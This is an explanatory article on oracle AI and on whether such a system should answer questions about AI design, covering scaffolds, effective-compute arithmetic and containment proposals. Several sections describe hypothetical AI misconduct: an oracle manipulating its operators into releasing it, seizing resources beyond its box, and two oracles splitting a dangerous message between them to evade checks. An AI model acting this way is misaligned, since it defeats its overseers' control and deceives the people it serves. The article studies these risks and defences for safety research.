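# Asking an oracle AI how to build better AI

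## What an oracle AI is and which questions count as questions about AI design

An oracle AI, or oracle for short, is an AI system whose only permitted output is answers to questions. Someone types in a question, the system returns an answer, and it does nothing else: it sends no emails, places no orders and runs no laboratory equipment. The term usually refers to a hypothetical system of very great ability, one that could answer questions in any field better than the best human experts. Nobody has built one. Writers on AI safety have discussed the idea since the 2000s as a way to get much of the benefit of very capable AI at less risk. (Computer scientists also use the word "oracle" for an imaginary black box that solves a given mathematical problem instantly, as a reader's comment on Arbital's *Oracle*, an online encyclopedia entry, points out. That is a different thing.)

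An oracle is usually contrasted with an agent, an AI system that pursues goals by taking a series of actions in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how far goals direct the system's behaviour, how intelligent the system is, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. The paper's example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may think as well as anyone but cannot act on the world. An oracle's affordances are close to zero, but not quite zero, because people read its answers and may do what they recommend.

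Suppose a hospital wants a treatment for a rare disease. An agent with this goal might search the literature, order chemicals, book laboratory time, and change its plan based on the results. An oracle would only describe a promising compound and the experiments that could test it.

### The oracle proposal

An oracle is appealing because it stops after answering, so a human can check the answer, show it to other experts, try it on a small scale or throw it away before anyone acts on it. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. A mathematical proof may take great insight to discover, yet a simple program can verify it line by line, so an operator could use a proof even from an oracle that nobody trusts. However, human oversight slows the work. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for an online reading group, observed that the burden of oversight might leave well-supervised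 systems unable to compete with more autonomous ones.

LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on a forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. The main early paper is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. They discussed how to measure an oracle's accuracy, how to confine it physically, and how hard it would be to program a system only to answer questions. They also considered how a clever system might manipulate its operators through conversation alone. They concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an equally general AI that was free to act.

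Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared oracles with other designs, including "genies", which carry out one command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which act on their own over long periods. Bostrom thought oracles had an advantage, since anyone who wanted to confine a genie securely might do better to deny it the means to act and ask it for blueprints instead. But he also thought that people could misuse a working oracle, and that the designs differ less than they seem to, since each could more or less emulate the others. Grace explained that this is because each can be used to make the others.

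Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone could build a powerful question-answerer without goals. He argued that to find a good answer, a system has to choose what to investigate, how to interpret the evidence and which answer to give, all of which is goal-directed. On this view, an oracle might itself be an agent. According to LessWrong, a system that aims at correct beliefs could form more of them with more computing power, so it would have a reason to seize resources outside its box. The definition of an oracle therefore covers only what the system may output, not how it works internally. Questions about AI design would be a problem either way, because even an honest oracle with no goals could supply the plans for a dangerous agent.

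The most developed recent proposal of this kind is the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues, which would learn to explain what it observes and assign probabilities to its explanations, but would not pursue goals. They suggest it could help human scientists, screen the actions that AI agents propose, and serve as a research tool for building even smarter AI more safely. Answering questions about AI design is therefore part of its intended purpose.

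### What counts as an AI-design question

A question is about AI design if its answer would help people build, train or run a more capable AI system, regardless of how the question is worded or why someone asks it.

Some questions are plainly about AI design. One could ask an oracle for a better architecture (the arrangement of a neural network's parts), for example "What design would learn language more efficiently than the Transformer?" The Transformer, introduced in 2017, underlies most of today's language models. It displaced the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one piece at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and extrapolated from them. They estimate that, at the scale of computing in use in 2017, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer cut the computation needed for a given level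 of performance by a factor of about 77.

A question about training efficiency might be, "With a fixed amount of computation, how large should the model be, and how much text should it learn from?" In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published an answer that favoured large models and relatively little text. In 2022 a group at DeepMind found a correction that can be stated in one sentence: model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction brought about a 3.7-fold benefit at the computing scale of 2023, assuming developers had followed the older rule and then switched to the newer one.

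Some questions about AI design concern training data, such as "Which web pages should we remove from this collection before training?" Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that better data explains a good part of recent progress. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the computing power.

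Questions about chip design also count, such as "How should we lay out a processor so that it spends less time fetching numbers from memory?" So do questions about scaffolds. A scaffold is software that makes a model work as an agent by feeding its outputs back to it and connecting them to tools. A typical question is "How should this software divide a week of programming among many copies of the model and check their work?" A basic scaffold is very simple. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even their Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach some goal, doing it and reporting what happened.

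Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has already had to draw a line of this kind. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's examples: pipelines for the main stage of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported an immediate backlash against the restriction from researchers and developers.

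### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute help in judging the worth of such an answer. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing power buys. Better methods raise it, and "methods" is usually taken to include better data. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory triples its computing power and also finds methods that are four times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold, so it can train a model that would previously have needed twelve times its original computing power. Answers about chips raise computing power, while answers about architecture, training or data raise algorithmic efficiency. Scaffolds fit the formula less neatly because they change what people can get out of a model after training.

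Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. They combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related a model's capability *C* to the computation *F* that went into training it:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in capability from additional computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* while *C* stays the same, the computation needed falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). They found that *k* was about 0.168 and that *b* rose by about 0.297 a year among the leading models. That gives exp(0.297/0.168), or roughly 6, so each year a developer needed about a sixth of the previous year's computation to reach the same capability.

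The figure is shaky because the value of *k* comes from only three families of models, and estimates across those families range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess also includes the later stages of training, for which public data are scarce.

A method's value may also depend on the scale at which it is used. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Most of the other improvements they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, and Epoch AI cautions that their conclusions extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of computation. If the pattern holds, the same answer from an oracle could be worth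 little to a hobbyist and a great deal to a company with a large data centre.

### Questions on the border

Defining AI design questions by their effects makes some questions hard to classify. One example from pure mathematics is "What is the smallest number of multiplications that will multiply two large matrices?" (A matrix is a grid of numbers.) Mathematicians have worked on this for decades for its own sake, but training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a method that was faster in practice would make every training run cheaper. Several of the fastest methods on paper save time only for matrices far too large for any real computer, so an operator might not know whether the question bears on AI until the answer arrives.

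Brain science raises the same difficulty. Someone who treats language disorders might naturally ask, "How does a child learn a new word after hearing it once or twice?" An AI engineer would also like to know, because language models need vastly more text than any child hears. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have long taken human cognition as a model. The answer might be a learning rule that engineers could copy, or it might depend on details of living cells and be of no use to them.

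Questions about AI safety may be the hardest to classify. For example, a good answer to "How can we tell from a model's internal workings whether it is deceiving us?" would help developers catch a deceptive model before they release it. It might also show them why a model fails at a difficult task and how to train the failure away, which would make the model more capable.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of this two-sidedness for one special case, in which an AI gives public advice to a defender and an attacker with directly opposed interests. Both have limited computing power, and the AI cannot tell which of them is reading. In almost all games of this type, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is comparatively easy. In those games,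 advice that always shows the defender her best strategy therefore also lets the attacker find his.

AI research differs from that contest because the people who make models safer and the people who make them more capable often work for the same company, and progress for one group need not be a loss for the other. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which revealing part of the information helps the defender as much as possible and gives the attacker nothing. So we can't conclude that every useful answer about safety must advance capability. The theorem does give reason to doubt that a sufficiently clever oracle could always phrase a fully helpful answer so that only the right people benefit.

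### Why present evidence is indirect

The leading models of late 2026 are agents, not oracles. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model it released in November, describes engineering work that runs for days and a lead model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, other AI workers that each do part of the job. Anthropic's rivals build agents too. Anthropic lists scores of 89.3% for its own model, 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of operating a computer.

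Evidence from such systems bears on oracles only by analogy, and it can overstate or understate what an oracle would achieve. When a company measures how much its models speed up its research, those models have often written the code and run the experiments themselves, which an oracle would leave to people. The measurement therefore probably overstates what an equally capable oracle would achieve by only answering questions. But a superintelligent oracle might have ideas that no present model could produce, in which case the measurement would be far too low. Evidence about people and institutions applies more directly, because companies already have to decide which subjects to restrict and whom to exempt, and users already object when companies get it wrong.

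People who accept that answers about AI design could be dangerous hold four main views on what an oracle's operators should do. The strictest is that they should never ask it about AI design. A less strict view would allow questions about AI safety but nothing else in the field. Others would allow all questions about AI design but give the answers only to developers who have shown they can be trusted with them. The most permissive view is that everyone should get the answers.

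## How an answer about AI design can undo the safety of an oracle

The point of an oracle is to give people the benefits of very capable AI without the dangers of an agent. An oracle that explains how to build better AI may defeat that purpose, because somebody can use the explanation to build the agent. The argument has four premises:

1. An oracle protects people only while nobody runs an equally capable agent without restrictions.
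2. A good answer to a question about AI design makes such an agent cheaper, or brings it sooner.
3. People can copy an answer, and nobody can recall it once it has spread.
4. Somebody who gets the answer will use it.

If all this is true, every good answer about AI design shortens the time the oracle keeps anyone safe. This can happen even if the oracle never lies or escapes and its operators mean well.

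The argument relies on the assumption that the agent would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so that it avoids unwanted behaviour. Someone who did know how to make an agent trustworthy might see nothing wrong with building one.

### Can an oracle protect people once agents exist?

A laboratory's restrictions on its oracle do not apply to other machines. Even if the laboratory keeps the oracle in a sealed room and checks every answer, an agent that somebody else runs will still be free to act.

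Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubts that this must end badly. He thinks a world that already had superintelligent security services could withstand superintelligent agents that appeared later. For example, people might have used oracles to find and repair flaws in their software before any agent could exploit them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, similarly suggest that the owners of leading models could use them for defence. But they warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so heavily that defenders would not be safe even with a better model.

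An oracle may therefore still protect people after agents exist. But people need time to prepare, and an answer about AI design would leave them less of it.

The premise is too weak in another respect, since the agent may not need to be as capable as the oracle. People have to read an oracle's answers and carry them out, which is slow. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on why systems that only give information tend to lose out to agents, illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. If human decisions take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast machine can only double its speed. In an attack on a computer network, a weaker agent might beat defenders who had to consult a stronger oracle at every step.

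### Two routes from an oracle to an agent

One way to turn an oracle into an agent is to put a scaffold around it. Suppose someone wants to make as much money as possible from a trading account. They write a short program that asks the oracle what to do next, carries out the advice through the account, reports the result to the oracle and asks again. The oracle still only answers questions, but it and the program together pursue a goal through a series of actions, which makes the combination an agent. This requires no new training and costs little more than running the oracle, but it does require constant access to the oracle.

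That need gives the operators a chance to stop it. They could refuse to answer questions of the form "What should I do next?", limit how many linked questions one person may ask, or accept questions only from people and not from programs. For their proposed oracle, the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues suggest combining technical guardrails, security around the system and legal rules. One guardrail would be another copy of the system, which would hold back an answer if releasing it would influence the world in ways that break ethical guidelines.

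Such measures work better against someone who sets out to build an agent than against people who gradually turn a tool into one. A reader of the LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time.

The other route is to train a new system. People ask the oracle for a better architecture, training method or way to choose data, and then use the answer on their own computers. The new system has no restrictions unless its builders add some. The oracle's operators could switch the oracle off at this point without affecting the new system.

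Guardrails around the oracle can't help once the answer gets out, so later safeguards have to apply to the people who build AI with it. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, which is hard to hide. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments require risk assessments for large training runs, monitor large-scale use of models and step in quickly when a model causes harm. They add that this oversight would address the most severe risks only for a time, because better methods keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires. An oracle's answer could suddenly make this problem much worse. For example, if a rule covered every training run above a certain amount of computation, and an answer cut the computation needed to a tenth, some dangerous runs would fall below the limit.

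Banning questions about AI design would not fully prevent an oracle's answers from undoing its safety. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of someone asking an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI, which may be far more effective than the others. For almost any goal, the best plan might therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan might not make this obvious. It could be a complicated scheme that turns the AI into an agent as a side effect, or that copies the AI's software into an agent's design. It could also lead people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice, which would indirectly make it an agent.

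Some readers of the post were unconvinced. One remarked that Google Maps does not give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells, and argued that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop would do just that. Another replied that telling the tool to suggest a plan and stop limits what the tool does, but not what the plan involves. This seems right, though it applies mainly to requests for ambitious plans, and there is little risk in asking for something like the melting point of an alloy.

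### How much sooner the agent arrives

The size of the harm depends partly on how much time an answer saves. Suppose a developer has effective compute *E*, that this grows *g*-fold each year, and that the agent requires effective compute *A*. The developer will be able to build the agent after ln(*A*/*E*) / ln *g* years. An answer that multiplies algorithmic efficiency by *k* also multiplies effective compute by *k*, so the wait falls to ln(*A*/*kE*) / ln *g* years. The difference is

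years gained = ln *k* / ln *g*

The time saved does not depend on the requirement *A*. A given answer saves the same amount of time whether the agent was five years away or thirty, unless the answer is good enough to close the whole gap, in which case the developer can start building at once.

An answer that makes methods ten times as efficient (*k* = 10) would make the agent arrive 2.1 years sooner if effective compute would have tripled each year anyway (*g* = 3). If effective compute would have grown 7.5-fold a year (*g* = 7.5), the agent would arrive 1.1 years sooner.

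Both rates are assumptions. The rate is 3 if a developer's computing power stays the same while methods become three times as efficient each year, and 7.5 if computing power also grows 2.5-fold a year.

Some evidence supports a threefold yearly improvement in methods. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an analysis of 231 models, found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found about threefold, based on the falling price of running models that achieve a given score on a test. It considered only open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and then divided by the fall in hardware prices. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because this paper measured the cost of running models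 and not of training them.

Newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's February 2026 essay on the subject, gives tenfold a year as his personal best guess for improvements in methods and data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. That is the relevant rate for a developer who is following the leaders. The 60-fold estimate combines the trends at several levels of capability, using weights the author chose subjectively.

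The growth rate of computing power also depends on which computing power is measured. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The computation used to train leading language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020.

The table shows how much time an answer saves under several combinations of these rates.

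| Yearly growth in efficiency of methods | Yearly growth in computing power | *g* | Years gained if *k* = 2 | Years gained if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | none | 3 | 0.63 | 2.10 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 15 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 50 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 60-fold | none | 60 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

A single answer saves less time when the field is already moving faster. With Ho's guess and fivefold growth in computing power (*g* = 50), a tenfold improvement in efficiency lets a leading developer build the agent only about seven months sooner. But operators would probably ask more than one question. Ten answers that each double efficiency would together multiply it by 1,024, which saves about 1.8 years even at *g* = 50. Answers that speed up research itself would also raise *g*, so their effect would be larger than the formula gives.

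The formula can also overstate the effect, because it assumes that researchers would not have found the same improvement themselves. If they would have found it a year later, the answer gives developers an advantage only for that year, so it brings the agent forward only if the agent becomes possible in that time.

The value of *k* also depends on the scale of computing, as the comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM suggested. An earlier estimate was that algorithms improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period at small scale and could account for less than a 10-fold improvement. They estimated that the other innovations in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10, so someone with little computing power would have gained less than 100-fold in all.

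### How much cheaper the agent becomes

An answer with *k* = 10 also cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run to $100 million, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. In their example from image recognition, better methods and cheaper hardware cut the cost of training a system to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Language models have become cheaper to train too. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

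Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models rises about 3.5-fold a year, or tenfold in 22 months. If an oracle's answer cut that cost to a tenth, anyone who could have afforded a leading training run 22 months ago could use the answer to match today's leading models.

They would also need chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that a lot of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, although those laboratories may capture a much larger share within a few years. They would need skilled engineers too, since large training runs are difficult even with a good recipe. An oracle that answers questions about AI design could presumably help with those difficulties.

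The developers with the most money would benefit too. A company that spends $1 billion could train a model that would previously have cost $10 billion. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and conclude from it that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest investors and reach smaller developers later. As more developers acquire these capabilities, coordination gets harder and the chance of an accident or deliberate misuse goes up.

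Society can prepare its defences in the interval between the first dangerous model and the wide spread of such models. If everyone gets the oracle's answer at the same time, and everyone's effective compute grows at the same rate, the interval begins earlier but stays the same length.

### Will the answer spread, and will anyone use it?

Some answers about AI design would be very easy to copy. The 2022 correction to the rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text can be stated in one sentence. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho points out that if other developers can easily reproduce an innovation, they will catch up soon after a breakthrough. Other answers would be harder to copy, because a new chip design is of little use without a factory that can make it, and a complete system for training a large model might involve a lot of code and practical know-how.

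Companies do keep some methods secret. Pilz and colleagues list private advances in algorithms among the reasons the largest investors pull ahead, though they also list industrial espionage among the ways capabilities spread. They contrast a model offered through a company's product, whose use the company can keep moderating, with a model whose parameters the company has released and can never take back. An answer about AI design can't be taken back once it is released either. But keeping it secret for even a year could be worthwhile. If methods improve tenfold a year anyway, others may find something as good in the meantime.

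A single person or organisation can undo the oracle's safety by using its answer to build an unrestricted agent, so the risk grows with the number of people who get the answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 developers get it and each independently has a 5% chance of using it this way. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

There are also good reasons to expect the individual chance to be well above 5%. People usually want a result, not advice on how to get it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a trader, who cannot use even excellent advice about which stock to hold for the next few microseconds. It also describes "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of computers. The human players contributed a good deal at first, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking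 on the wrong square. According to the essay, laws or fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, likewise argues that AI companies are making their systems more like agents because it is good business. Bengio and colleagues also note that some people want superintelligent machines to replace humanity and might release a dangerous system on purpose.

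*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if people are going to build agents whatever happens, systems that plan very well but do not act will make those agents more dangerous, because the agents can use the systems' plans. An oracle is a planner of this kind. The post suggests that it may be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that agents arrive when there is less planning ability for them to use. This suggestion depends on agents being inevitable, and few people who worry about agents would want to speed up their development on that assumption.

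### Was the oracle safe to begin with?

One objection is that an oracle may not be safe in the first place. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a powerful question-answerer already works like a goal-seeker. Even telling someone the time involves pursuing a goal, though it doesn't feel that way. You want to answer, you look at a watch you bought for the purpose, and you use a brain that took years to learn how to do these things. An AI that answers much harder questions has to find one of very few right answers among a vast number of possible outputs, and perhaps improve its own program along the way. Yudkowsky thought that any process powerful enough to do this would be dangerous unless it shared human values. His example of what might go wrong was an AI that filled the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

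Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the opposite view in a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes. He described an agent as a program that calculates which action would best serve some purpose and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the result. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows you the best one, and it has no reason to trick you into taking it. Karnofsky argued that as long as programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can always choose the version that only displays the result.

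Karnofsky's description fits software whose steps people wrote themselves. It may not fit a system that has learned its own ways of searching for answers, since that search might involve planning that nobody intended or can see. Yudkowsky said that building a safe oracle would require solving much of the problem of making AI share human values, but he did not say that an oracle was impossible.

If Yudkowsky is right, questions about AI design are among the worst to ask an oracle, because its operators would be building a machine designed by a system whose aims they do not know. Asking for a design that is guaranteed to be good would not help. Yudkowsky concluded that any oracle able to answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would already have to contain a solution to the whole problem. Checking the answer would be no easier, because the operators would need an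 exact account of what "the right thing" is. If Karnofsky is right, the oracle itself is harmless, and the four premises apply fully to it.

### Does following an oracle's advice make it an agent?

Some people hold that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system if people follow its answers. In an online discussion of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, one reader wrote that an oracle is an agent if you plan to act on its advice in any way. If so, questions about AI design would pose no special problem, because every useful answer would be equally dangerous.

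Another reader replied that this misses why agents are worrying, which is that an agent chooses its outputs for their effects. If you plan to resist, it will choose different outputs to get the same result. An oracle that works as intended chooses an answer because the answer is true, and would give the same one whatever you planned to do with it. Following its advice does not change how it chooses. The same reader accepted that a scaffold could turn an oracle into a dangerous agent, and left self-fulfilling predictions out of the argument.

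The reply seems convincing for most questions, but less so when people put an answer straight to use. A third participant imagined someone asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing it without reading it. Even if the oracle aimed only to give a correct answer, the robot will do whatever the code makes it do. A question about AI design is the extreme case, because what people build from the answer can be an agent even if the oracle is not.

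### Would anyone need a general agent?

Drexler raises a different objection, that people with good enough AI services would have little reason to build a general agent. He observes that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, writing tests, searching for better architectures and laying out chips, and that none of them requires a system that can do everything. As AI takes over more of these tasks, progress speeds up, which makes the rest easier to automate. He calls this arrangement "comprehensive AI services". Recursive self-improvement is spread across many specialised systems, with people directing how the results are used. Because one of the services would be developing new services, the arrangement could eventually do anything a general agent could.

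Drexler distinguishes basic research, which produces better algorithms and other building blocks, from applications that affect the world. He thinks basic research could go very fast with little human supervision, since an algorithm does nothing until someone applies it, and that care is necessary mainly when people apply the results. An oracle that answered questions about AI design would fit easily into this view.

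The people who do the research may not be the ones who apply it, and Drexler concedes much of this. He writes that the AI services he describes "would lower barriers" to developing general agents, that many people want to build such agents, and that somebody probably will "unless actively prevented". He also says that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted.

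People still disagree about how strong the incentive to build agents is. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that it is stronger than Drexler supposes, because agents would be better at thinking as well as at acting. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment when it is unsure, and decide how long to work on a problem. It can also choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should be at least as good as any tool.

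The market has mostly gone the way the essay predicted, since the leading developers now sell agents. But Drexler was partly right. He always expected AI services to include agents with stable, limited tasks, and a system in which one model assigns work to a thousand others looks something like his network of services. He thought people would have no reason to build an agent that pursues open-ended goals and rewrites itself.

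Drexler hoped that powerful services would come first and that people would use them to prepare for such agents. For an oracle's operators, this would mean asking for defences early and putting them in place before anyone else could use its answers to build an agent. Whether they would have enough time depends on how quickly those answers spread and how much computing power the agent still requires.

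## The view that questions about AI design should never be asked

The strictest of the four views is that an oracle's operators may ask it about subjects such as medicine, energy or law, but should never ask it about AI design, whatever their reason.

Much of the case for this view comes from Steve's forum post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, which makes a weaker claim. Steve was replying to people who thought oracles were pointless because somebody would build agents anyway. Assuming that people could make an oracle honest, he argued that a less restrained system would always achieve more than a safe one, so someone would always be tempted to build it. He concluded that the world has to agree to stop at some point, and he thought oracles were a good place to do so.

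One of Steve's reasons for stopping there was that it leaves a technical barrier between the permitted system and the forbidden one. Suppose the law allows agents that ask permission before they act and bans agents that don't. A single rogue employee could turn the first kind into the second by deleting the code that asks for permission. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. Steve admitted that the barrier was probably not very high and would depend on how people built the oracle and controlled access to it.

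For people without access to the oracle, the barrier is mostly a lack of knowledge, and an answer about AI design would supply that knowledge. If the barrier is the reason for stopping at oracles, it makes little sense to ask the oracle questions whose answers would remove it.

Refusing a harmless question is also a much less serious mistake than releasing a harmful answer, because operators can later reverse only the refusal.

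Steve did not conclude that questions about AI design should never be asked. He also argued that if the first oracle was too weak, people could ask it how to build a stronger one or how to design a safe agent, and both are questions about AI design. Supporters of a ban therefore have to keep his argument about the barrier and reject this one. Steve offered the whole post with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a note that it no longer reflected his thinking.

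### A rule on what people may ask

The simplest approach is to forbid the subject of AI design. Reviewers could read every question before it reaches the oracle and every answer before it is released, perhaps with the help of classifiers like those that already screen requests to some public models. The answers need review because an ambitious plan for something else may include building an AI.

Steve wanted a rule that outsiders could verify, and suggested that the most capable systems should be "not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen". A ban on questions about AI design is harder to verify, because an inspector can see whether a computer has a network cable but has to understand a question to know how the answer could be used. Someone could also disguise a question about AI by splitting it into smaller ones about algebra and electronics.

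Reviewers would also be under pressure. One reader of Steve's post imagined a company that had profited from every upgrade to its AI for years. If told that the next upgrade would cross a forbidden line, the company would insist that the system was still within the limit, especially if its restraint would benefit a competitor. An engineer who wanted a faster way to multiply matrices could similarly insist, with some justification, that the question was pure mathematics.

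Still, a complete ban leaves less to argue about than a partial one, because reviewers only have to decide whether a question concerns AI, not whether it is a good one.

### Limiting the answers

Operators could instead restrict the form of the answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs that do this. It assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward by escaping, and could send at least one message that would lead people to release it. Without the restrictions, such an oracle would send that message.

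Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can't send it, because it can only choose from a short list:

1. The operators write a list of permitted answers, none of which could plausibly lead to an escape. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no".
2. The oracle picks one.
3. The operators act on the answer, see how well it turns out and reward the oracle accordingly.
4. The episode ends. Later answers have no effect on this reward, so the oracle gains nothing by spreading a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers.

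For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which share will do best next week. If the list *L* has |*L*| companies and the chosen one turns out to rank *r*-th, the reward is

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1)

which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst.

Armstrong and O'Rourke do not rule out questions about AI design. One of their sample questions for an oracle is which of several research projects, including some in machine learning, is most likely to succeed. They suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

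Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 candidate designs for a new model and must train and test them all to find the best. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the oracle can name the best one in 10 bits, little more than a computer uses to store a single letter. That answer can save up to 1,024 test runs, worth about $1 billion if each run costs $1 million. Even if the laboratory tests both the oracle's choice and a random design to reward the oracle, it makes two runs instead of 1,024. Doubling the list adds only one bit to the answer, so 20 bits would be enough to choose from more than a million designs.

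Armstrong and O'Rourke also discuss a question with 1,024 possible answers, but they are worried about escape. If operators think that only messages of up to 5 bits are safe, they might ask each of two oracles for half of the answer. Each oracle could then supply half of a dangerous message, unless the operators can check the first half before they run the second oracle.

A short list does prevent the oracle from contributing a design that no human has thought of. It also saves much less if the candidates are all mediocre, or if tests on small models would have identified the best one anyway.

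The other design, the "counterfactual" oracle, can give answers of any length. It works by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads what it wrote:

1. The operators ask for a quantity *F* that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its prediction, *o*.
3. Usually, the oracle then shuts down with no reward, and only afterwards do people read the prediction.
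4. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens. Nobody ever reads the prediction. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> · *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not, and *S* is a score such as −(*F* − *o*)², whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. A message that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward in any case where it has readers. Its best strategy is to predict what *F* would be if nobody saw the prediction.

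Events may turn out differently when people see a prediction than when they don't. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course for a profit of 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for those that investors read.

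This limitation hardly matters for AI design, because a model's score on a fixed test does not depend on whether anyone read a forecast of it. A laboratory could ask what score each of a thousand designs would get, and have an automatic system train and test them whenever the forecasts were erased. The forecasts would be honest and very useful for building a more capable AI. Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs address manipulation, and if they succeed, they make an oracle more reliable on every subject, including AI design.

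### An oracle for a single field

A ban would depend less on the operators' judgement if the oracle knew only one field. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) calls such a system a "domain-specific oracle" and mentions physics and cell biology as possible fields. The paper concentrates on mathematics, where primitive versions already exist. Computer algebra systems calculate integrals and solve equations, and theorem provers help people construct proofs that a computer can check step by step.

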